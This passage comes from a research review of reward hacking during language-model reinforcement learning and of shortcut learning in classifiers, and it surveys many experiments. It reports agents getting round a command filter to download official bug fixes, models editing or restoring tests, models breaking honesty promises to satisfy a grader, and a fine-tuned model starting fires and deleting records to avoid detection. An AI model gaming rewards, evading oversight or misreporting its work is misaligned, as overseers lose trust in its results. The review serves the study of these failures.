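The share of cheating examples in the training data affected how quickly hacking increased and how common it became. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% with all three shares, but got there sooner when the share was larger. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% with the smallest share and at roughly half with the two larger ones.

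Llama3.2-3B had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger dataset, even though that dataset contained more hacks than the 5% version, which had 100. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks matters more than their number. But the larger dataset also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, which probably made the model better at the game, so a higher *p* could explain some of its resistance.

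### Long training without much hacking

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, expected reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking but had trouble getting it to. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and included clues that made each exploit possible to work out. It then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trying different settings, mixtures of exploits and a second attempt after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

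In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this slow rise overstates the hacking, because many of the answers counted as hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the weak tests missed.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily transfer hacking from one problem to another, and a fine-tuning experiment supports this. After training on examples of 13 exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of a different set of 13 when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

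But Qwen3-4B hacked in all of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard problems, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. In their environment, the same replacement function works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same hack. EleutherAI's problems spread the rewards across 26 exploits, and learning one may not help a model with the next.

Results from a later EleutherAI model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, help to separate these explanations. The model is a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on documents that describe how to exploit graders. When told to hack and given a description of the grader, it succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary model. Reinforcement learning then produced near-total hacking within tens of steps on sets where many problems were open to the three kinds of exploit it used most, but not on sets where few were. The starting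 model was the same, so the difference came from how often the training problems allowed an exploit the model already tended to use.

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, each pattern of empty answer had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time the model clearly began to exploit it. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. The untouched model earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, so at that rate it would need more than 7,800 steps to collect even 234. The runs lasted 300 steps, so longer training might eventually have led to hacking, unless honest training eliminated the patterns first.

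The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much a model has been trained unless the learning rate stays the same. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate less than half the usual one seems to have kept hacks below half of all answers until the runs ended.

### New exploits late in training

Agents with command-line access have many more possible exploits, and longer training can bring out ones that developers did not foresee. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on bugs from real software projects. If the environment includes a project's later history, an agent can look up the official fix there. In later stages of training, the agents found many new ways to get the fix. They tried to reconnect the local copy of a project to GitHub, where the project is hosted, or to download the history with other commands.

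The Qwen team responded with a filter that blocks any command containing both a code repository link and a word such as "git" or "curl", and tells the agent which action is prohibited. After improving the filter, the team inspected runs by hand and found that it had effectively eliminated the hacking. Training continued on the same kind of task, so longer training did not inevitably lead to more hacking once the filter had blocked the exploit.

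The filter covers only one way of finding a solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that retrieved a fix from a project's stored history without downloading anything. In other tasks, the model copied working code from a folder left over from building the software, or from a second copy of the source code. The developers removed the history and the extra copies, and restored protected test files before grading.

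Neither project establishes whether agents turn to new exploits because some bugs remain too hard for them or because training has made them better at using the command line. Measuring both *p* and the agents' ability to find the stored fix at several points in training would help distinguish these explanations.

### Preferences that shift towards the grader

Longer training may also change how a model responds to graders in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, these preferences are swapped.

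The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Copies of an early version broke the promise in 40% of attempts when the documents described the grader as favouring completion, and in 24% when the documents described it as favouring honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

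The grader's supposed preferences had more influence on the late version, but this doesn't mean that it broke promises more often in general. The early version had broken them in well over 40% of attempts before it saw any documents, and either set of documents reduced the rate. Tests of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, gave a similar result. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

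Højmark and colleagues did not measure how often o3 hacked during training, and a model's behaviour can become more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader without the model finding a flaw to exploit. They did find that a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to hack was more sensitive to these beliefs, which shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. The o3 results also come from a single training run, during which the model also became more capable, so they can't isolate the effect of the number of training steps.

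### Gradual or sudden?

A hack that starts out rare can spread for a long time before anyone notices it. Suppose each rewarded hack increases the log of the hack rate by the same small amount. The number of hacks in a training step is proportional to the current hack rate *h*, so the growth becomes faster as hacks become more common. While they are still rare, this gives

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)

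where *h*₀ is the starting rate, *t* is the number of steps so far and *T* is roughly the step at which hacking takes over. With a starting rate of 0.1% and a takeover at step 100, the hack rate would be only 0.2% at step 50 and 1% at step 90. A plot of the run would look flat for most of its length and then shoot up, although the way each reward affects the model never changes.

The formula also makes *T* inversely proportional to the starting rate, which agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding about exposure. But it leaves out improvement at the honest task and the effects of one problem on another. These omissions matter, since Deng and colleagues found that models with higher starting rates sometimes turned to hacking later than models with lower rates.

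Hacks that are already common should spread more gradually. In Wong and colleagues' medical task, the model already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, and its hack rate rose gradually. Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. If ten runs each jump from almost no hacking to almost constant hacking at different steps, their average climbs slowly. The steady trend in o3 could likewise hide sharper changes on individual tests.

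*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that a score based on direct probes of the model began to rise about 40 steps before the hack rate did. Higher scores predicted more hacking later, even among saved versions of the model that still hacked rarely.

A developer who watches only the hack rate may therefore have little time to stop training before hacking takes over. Stopping in time also means giving up anything the model would still have learned honestly. Deng and colleagues found that honest accuracy up to the point of takeover was 4.7% higher, in relative terms, under the problem orders that delayed hacking than under the standard ones.

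## Do shortcuts learned from labelled data follow the same rule?

Classifiers such as the pneumonia detector learn from labelled examples, where the usual shortcut is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. If networks take shortcuts because they lack ability, they should rely on such cues only when they can't learn the true feature. With labelled data, an experimenter can test this by removing the cue and checking whether the same network then learns the true feature.

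### Why networks learn the easy cue first

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is an easy cue that fails only on polar bears, while shape almost always works but is harder to learn.

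*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a smaller example. Each input is a list of numbers that are all +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two numbers differ and negative if they are the same. The third number matches the label in, say, 90% of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The third number alone therefore gives 90% accuracy, while the first or second alone gives only 50%, because the label depends on whether those two differ.

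Training starts from small random weights. The third number agrees with the label, so its weight grows from the first steps. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself, so any progress towards the true rule depends on a slight chance imbalance in the starting weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns to use the third number first, and exponentially fast.

The cue then removes much of the pressure to learn anything else. With the usual loss function, each example changes the network in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. This probability averages 0.5 at the start. It falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 once the network's confidence in the cue matches the cue's 90% accuracy. For a cue that fails in one example in a thousand, it falls to 0.002.

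Shah and colleagues tested how far this bias goes by joining two pictures into one. In one class, each image had a handwritten 0 next to a car, and in the other a handwritten 1 next to a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the vehicles made no difference to their answers, but randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so it had not used a feature it could learn well.

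Networks can rely on a simple cue even when other features would give higher accuracy. Shah and colleagues created artificial data with a simple cue that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features that each allowed 100%. Six small networks all relied on the cue alone and scored 94–95% on new data. With the cue removed, the same networks scored 100%, so they could have learned the more accurate solution.

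Later work suggests that such extreme results are not inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the paired digits and vehicles. It treats a network's highest-ranked components as its most important features, and on that basis finds that networks generally do pay attention to the vehicles. The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) adds a misleading pixel to pictures of digits and compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the classic training method, with Muon, a newer one. SGD learned the digits better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. The paper's explanation is that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is more dominant, while Muon learns both at once.

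### How much easier, and how much evidence?

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two things determine which feature a model uses. One is *relative extractability*, or how easily the model can pick out the true feature compared with the cue. The other is the share of training examples in which the cue appears without the true feature and the label contradicts the cue.

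They measured extractability as the number of bits it would take to send someone the labels for a feature. The labels would be sent one block at a time, and the receiver would train a model on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. A feature that the model learns quickly needs few bits, because the predictions soon become good.

In the first experiment, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers and the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the true feature was the presence of the number 1, both features took a few hundred bits, and the network learned to ignore the cue when only 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples contradicted it. When the true feature was whether the first and last numbers match, which took about 398,000 bits, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue.

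Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 datasets with different pairs of features. In one, the verb had to agree with its subject, but the noun just before the verb was also singular in every grammatical sentence. A model that checked only the nearest noun could accept the ungrammatical sentence "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman". The easier the true feature was relative to the cue, the fewer examples contradicting the cue a model needed before it used the true feature almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, two models widely used at the time. Both could learn the true feature in all 20 datasets when tested on it in isolation.

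In most cases, relative extractability predicted behaviour better than the difficulty of either feature alone. This is a correlation across datasets, and Lovering and colleagues did not change a feature's extractability to see whether behaviour changed as a result.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the same idea into a quantitative prediction. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description consists of the rule itself plus whatever the rule fails to predict. A complicated rule costs more at the outset but can save bits on every example, so it becomes worthwhile at

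*N* = (extra bits to describe the true rule) / (bits it saves per example)

For example, a cue that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. If a perfect rule takes 4,700 more bits to describe than the cue, the network switches to the rule at about 10,000 examples. With a cue that is right 99% of the time, it switches at about 58,000. A cue that is always right leaves no uncertainty for the rule to remove, so switching has no benefit.

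Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to say whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, with the digit's colour as an unreliable cue. They estimated how hard each rule was to learn, using a measure like Lovering and colleagues', then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. Across all settings, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched rules had a correlation of 0.976. The central finding of 2021 has therefore held up and become more precise, although this test used small networks trained from scratch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making the true rule easier to learn, so that a network needs fewer examples to adopt it.

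### Does the true feature arrive later?

More training helps only if the remaining examples still push the network towards the true feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when exceptions to the cue are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right where the cue works and almost always wrong where it fails, even after seeing enough data to learn the true rule if there were no cue. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, their preliminary simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the cue, with separate groups of neurons handling the two.

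In other tasks, models never learn the true feature because they learn the cue instead. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies models that must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. In training, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can get most steps right by looking up which node comes after the last one. The hard part is choosing the right branch at the start. Once the model has learned the lookup, the later steps no longer help it learn to make that choice, and it never does. It therefore fails even on new problems of the kind it trained on, whereas most spurious cues cause errors only when the data change.

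A shortcut can also persist alongside the intended method. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models to write out the steps of arithmetic problems in which a few special values give a direct clue to the answer. Throughout training, the models skipped steps more often on problems with those values.

With more data, a network can even switch from the true feature to a cue that is harder to learn. In a second experiment by Marty and colleagues, each picture also had one of many small watermarks, and the watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did. Networks used the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples to memorise them. The agents that found new ways to download official fixes late in training may have made a similar switch, although they also had to discover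 the exploit themselves.

### Do larger networks rely less on cues?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger networks can have a higher error rate on the group they classify worst. They trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. In the larger networks, the worst group was blond men. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Widening the network up to 96-fold improved its average accuracy but raised its worst-group error above 60%. In a second task, telling water birds from land birds on misleading backgrounds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6% and the best very large model had one of 42.4%.

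Their explanation is that a large network can use the cue for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. A small network can't memorise them, so it has to find a rule that covers both. In simulations, making the network larger did harm only when the cue was much easier to read than the true feature and the exceptions were rare.

The result also depends on the training method. Sagawa and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare groups, and without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) examined training without the extra weight and found that larger models generally did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on it in the bird task and a language task.

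*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images to text, without training them further. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on hair colour. The correlation was only 0.05 on pictures of cars where both the background and a nearby object could mislead the model.

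Larger models often have more or better training data, so the researchers compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 0.56 percentage points lower on hair colour and 4.22 points lower on cars. On cars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average reflects a few big drops more than a consistent effect. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than size did, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. Increasing a model's size therefore does not always cause the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found, but it does not reliably reduce shortcuts either.

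### Cues inside a prompt

A language model can also pick up a cue from a few examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added an irrelevant word or sentence to the examples with one label, then added it to test texts with the other label. A model that relied on the addition would get those texts wrong.

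They concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The table gives averages over their four datasets for Meta's OPT models.

| Model | Accuracy without the cue | Drop with a word | Drop with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

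The trend comes mostly from the largest model and the single-word cue. With the sentence cue, the drop in accuracy hardly changes with model size, and the largest model still ends up slightly more accurate than the smallest because it started higher. Tang and colleagues also compared two GPT-2 models, but the smaller one was at chance even without the cue, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

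Other early tests did find models getting worse with size. In the hindsight neglect test, the model reads about a bet and says whether it was worth taking, given the odds. In the examples, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose, so a model can learn to judge by the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier models began near chance on this test and fell below it as their training grew. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), most of the three newer models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3) were nearly perfect on this and a similar test. They differ from the older models in post-training and in their use of written reasoning, so size alone may not explain why they do better.

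Other cues still mislead current models, with no steady relation to size:

- *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) varied irrelevant features of documents that models consulted to answer questions. Qwen2.5 models generally became more robust from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then less robust at 72 billion on most of the features. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less robust than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from.
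- *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental patterns, such as leaving out the usual introduction when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend.
- *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about images with 124 kinds of misleading context, and even leading models often relied on the context. Fine-tuning on artificial examples made models more robust to kinds they had not seen, but lowered their overall performance.

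### When a network has too few layers

In most of these experiments the network could have learned the true feature. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies a case closer to the gap hypothesis, in which the network can't carry out the obvious method. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The obvious way to find out whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s is to read one symbol at a time and flip a switch at every 1. A transformer with 16 layers can't do 100 such steps in a single pass.

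It can instead count all the 1s in parallel and then check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues call any method with far fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols a shortcut, even if it always gives the right answer. They prove that a transformer can use a shortcut to simulate any machine with a finite number of states. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

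They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such tasks, using sequences of 100 symbols. On every task, the best of 20 runs scored above 99%. But accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell when the sequences were longer or had an unusual number of 1s. A computational shortcut can solve this task correctly in principle, but the networks had probably learned the answers only for totals common in training.

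When transformers instead wrote down each intermediate state and attended mostly to recent ones, they stayed perfectly accurate on the longer and unusual sequences. Writing down the states gave them the extra computation they needed to work step by step, as the gap hypothesis would predict, although attending mostly to recent states may also have helped.

Later studies support this result. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that language models trained to follow a series of rearrangements learned a parallel method like the one Liu and colleagues describe. Some first used an easy check, like testing whether a number is odd or even, to rule out some of the possible answers. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers still fail at such tasks when the tasks are written as computer code, while some networks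 that process symbols in order succeed. Written reasoning helps only some models on long inputs. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one.

### From spurious cues to reward hacks

How easy a shortcut is relative to the intended solution also matters in reward hacking. A network may use a cue even when it could learn the true feature, much as some agents copied answers to tasks they could have solved honestly. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on the measure from Lovering and colleagues and finds that models also favour features that are easier to extract when they are trained with a reward instead of labels.

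Contradicting examples matter for hacks too, and a hack that always works is worse than most spurious cues because the training data contains none. A network that judges hair colour by gender is penalised when it misclassifies a blond man in the training data. If a grader accepts every program that replaces its tests, the model is never penalised for the hack. In Marty and colleagues' terms, the honest method is harder to learn and brings no offsetting benefit, so more data of the same kind does not push the model to switch. A grader that catches the hack on some problems provides the missing contradicting examples.

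Unlike a coding agent, a network trained on labelled data doesn't choose whether to break a rule it has been given. The hair-colour network was never told to ignore gender, and it couldn't have learned from its training data that its designers wanted this. A coding agent can identify an instruction to leave the tests alone and still edit them. Stricter prompts made GPT-5 cheat far less on some impossible tasks without making any of them solvable. The relative ease of the shortcut can't explain that drop by itself, because the drop also depends on how the model responds to being told what is allowed.

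## Does a larger model, trained the same way, hack less?

The gap hypothesis's second prediction is that stronger models hack less on a fixed set of tasks. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores in more capable released models, but those models also differ in how their developers trained them. Training several sizes of one model family the same way better isolates the effect of size. That effect varies across such tests, as it does for classifiers' use of spurious cues.

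### Small agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents were small control networks, not language models. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards across the four simulations, each standing in for a "true" reward that they tracked but did not train on. They varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

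Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward. The true reward fell with size in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the agent drives a car joining a highway. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the flawed reward is for high average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car was stuck.

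The smaller networks behaved as intended and the larger ones cheated, which is the opposite of the second prediction. Stopping the car scored higher than merging well, so better driving could not remove the incentive to cheat. On programming tests, by contrast, a correct program scores as high as a hack.

In the other four cases, making the network larger did no harm. One Riverraid setup rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they also earned points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level. With another Riverraid reward, adding parameters did not lower the true reward, but training longer eventually did.

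### Language models trained against a judge

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that scores answers after learning from human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern they call over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning it followed

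*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The constant *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how quickly it fades, so the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *β* and about the same *α*, so the peak came later and was higher.

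The size of the model in training mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from training, but the *d* at which its gold score peaked and the difference between its proxy and gold scores were both almost the same as for the smaller model. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner. They tested only two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may break down for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

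Later studies extended these results but mostly examined the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from ten thousand to a hundred million improves performance by only about 40%. This formula does not include the size of the model being trained.

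Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. The model writes two stories for each prompt, a judge picks one, and training makes stories like that one more likely. The judge always had 4 billion parameters, and a separate gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results.

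With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger models wrote better stories by the gold judge's ratings. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest peak in those ratings but began to decline after about 130 of roughly 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller models peaked near the end. Larger models may have exploited this judge's weaknesses sooner, as Raychev and colleagues suggest, or they may just have learned faster. The result does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured training by distance from the original model rather than by steps.

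The good results with the verdict-only judge also don't prove that larger models hacked less. In one of those runs, with a 4-billion-parameter writer and a judge of the same size, 94% of the stories from the best-rated point in training had the same opening line. The gold judge was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may have favored some of the same features as the training judge. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs from the two kinds of training, it chose the one from training with the verdict-only judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

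### Fewer hacks, but worse answers

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer questions about pictures and to refuse risky ones. They compared two rewards. The *outcome-only* reward depends mainly on whether the model refuses when it should. The *answer-aware* reward also gives credit for words that appear in a reference answer.

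A much larger model judged the answers. The *hacking rate* is the share it classed as hacks, such as needless refusals and generic replies. The *worse rate* is the share it scored below the answer the same-size model gave before reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
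| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Hacking fell with size under both rewards, but under the outcome-only reward there is no clear improvement beyond 8 billion parameters. The test had only 320 questions, so the difference between 19.1% and 18.3% is about three answers. Under the outcome-only reward, the largest model still had a worse rate of 54.9%, about twice its worse rate under the answer-aware reward.

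The outcome-only reward may explain why size helped with one measure and not the other. Refusing a risky question earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless question earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. A model that is unsure whether a question is risky therefore scores higher on average by refusing when the chance of risk is above one third. About 36% of the training questions were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would score highest by refusing everything. A model that could always tell them apart would have no reason to refuse a harmless question. Needless refusal is thus a fallback for a model that can't do the task, and it should become less common as models improve, as the gap hypothesis predicts.

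The same reward does not measure the quality of an answer, however capable the model is. A generic reply to a harmless question scores as well as a careful one, and slightly higher if it is shorter, because the reward deducts 0.01 points per word. This may be why the largest model gave fewer needless refusals but still gave worse answers than before in more than half of cases. The worse rate also holds larger models to a higher standard, because it compares each model's answers with its own earlier ones.

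Larger models may hack less partly because they started out better, and not because of how they responded to the reward. Yao and colleagues therefore separately examined the answers that earned more reward than the model's earlier answer to the same question. Hacks were more common among these than among all answers, for both the smallest and the largest model and under both rewards. Training seems to have favoured hacks in both models, although some of the higher-reward answers may have replaced earlier hacks.

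In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, whatever the question, and little or nothing for anything else, including honest answers. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and at 67–68% with RLOO, a related algorithm. It fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with a third algorithm, DAPO. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models can keep their answers more varied under DAPO. If so, size can reduce hacking even when larger models earn no more from honest answers, but only under some training methods.

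### The same climb at three sizes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. During training, GPT-4o-mini checked which criteria each answer met. It was a weak verifier, agreeing with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria. Many of its errors were simple, such as giving full credit when an answer contained only one of two required elements.

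Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria each model had newly gained credit for. They define the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members reject. The rate began near 39% at every size and rose by about 25 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gave all three models similar rewards, but the panel gave the larger ones higher scores.

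Like the hack share of passes, the exploitation rate can rise simply because a model stops making real progress. The 7-billion-parameter model's exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% under a stronger verifier, but that model also kept making real progress until late in training, so the comparison does not rule out this explanation.

The panel's scores peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model, at step 200 for the 14-billion model and at step 400, the end of the run, for the 32-billion model. By the panel's standards, the largest model was still improving after the other two had begun to decline, even though the share of its new credit that was false had risen as much as theirs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each size only once, so the differences in timing may be partly chance.

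### Models already taught to hack

Size can also affect how far a learned hack spreads. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on about 750 tasks. The example responses earned the highest reward, by hacking where possible. The hacks in training did only minor harm, while those in the test did serious harm. In one task, a drone earns points for every fire it detects, and can earn more by starting fires with a welding torch and deleting the record.

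On test tasks where the model had to avoid detection, GPT-4.1's rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%, while GPT-4.1-mini's rose less. When no training tasks involved oversight, GPT-4.1's rate on the same kind of test still rose from 23% to 50%, but GPT-4.1-mini's did not change significantly.

Only a hack can earn a high reward on these test tasks, so being better at honest work could not reduce hacking in this experiment. The experiment also counts only hacks that succeed undetected. A smaller model that tries to hack and gets caught does not raise the rate, so part of the difference in hacking rates may reflect skill rather than willingness. The two models received the same fine-tuning, but they may have differed in their earlier training as well as in size.

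*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models that already hacked and trained them on their own labels to make them more consistent. This reduced hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It reduced hacking in none of the runs on models with 70 billion, where the average hacking rate rose by 23%. The paper suggests that larger models carry out hacks more coherently, which makes the behaviour harder to disturb. This explanation is tentative because there were only ten runs at the larger size.

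### Two effects of size

A larger model is more likely to succeed honestly, but it is also better at finding an exploit, making it work and applying it to new tasks. Suppose honest work and hacks earn the same reward when they succeed. If a small model's honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and its hacks 10%, training favours honest work. If a larger model's honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and its hacks 90%, training favours hacks, even though honest attempts now succeed three times as often.

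If the hack is simple enough to always work at either size, the same growth in honest ability reduces the hack's advantage from 80 percentage points to 40. So whether a larger model hacks more or less depends on how the experiment sets up the honest route and the exploit.

| Experiment | Can honest work earn as much as the hack? | How hard is the exploit? | Hacking in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
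| Merging traffic | No | Small networks did not learn it | Appears abruptly |
| Needless refusals | Yes, if the model can recognise risky questions | Easy | Less common |
| One rewarded phrase | No | Easy | Unchanged with two algorithms, less common with a third |
| Medical rubrics | Yes, if the model can fully meet the criteria | Easy | Same rise in the false share of new credit |
| Serious-harm tasks after fine-tuning | No | Requires working out a plan | More common |

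As models got larger, hacking fell most clearly where the exploit was easy and honest work could earn as much, and rose most clearly where the exploit took some skill and honest work could not earn as much. The medical rubrics fit this pattern less well, perhaps because the exploitation rate leaves out most of the benefit of honest improvement. The result from Li, Woo and colleagues fits better, since giving more weight to correct answers stopped an easy second reward from taking over in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

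Deng and colleagues provide evidence on whether hacking also spreads differently in a larger model. They built a simulator that learns from training records how rewarding a correct answer or a hack on one problem changes a model's behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups, none of which had been used to fit it. Its only data on the larger model's behaviour was how often that model solved or hacked each problem before training.

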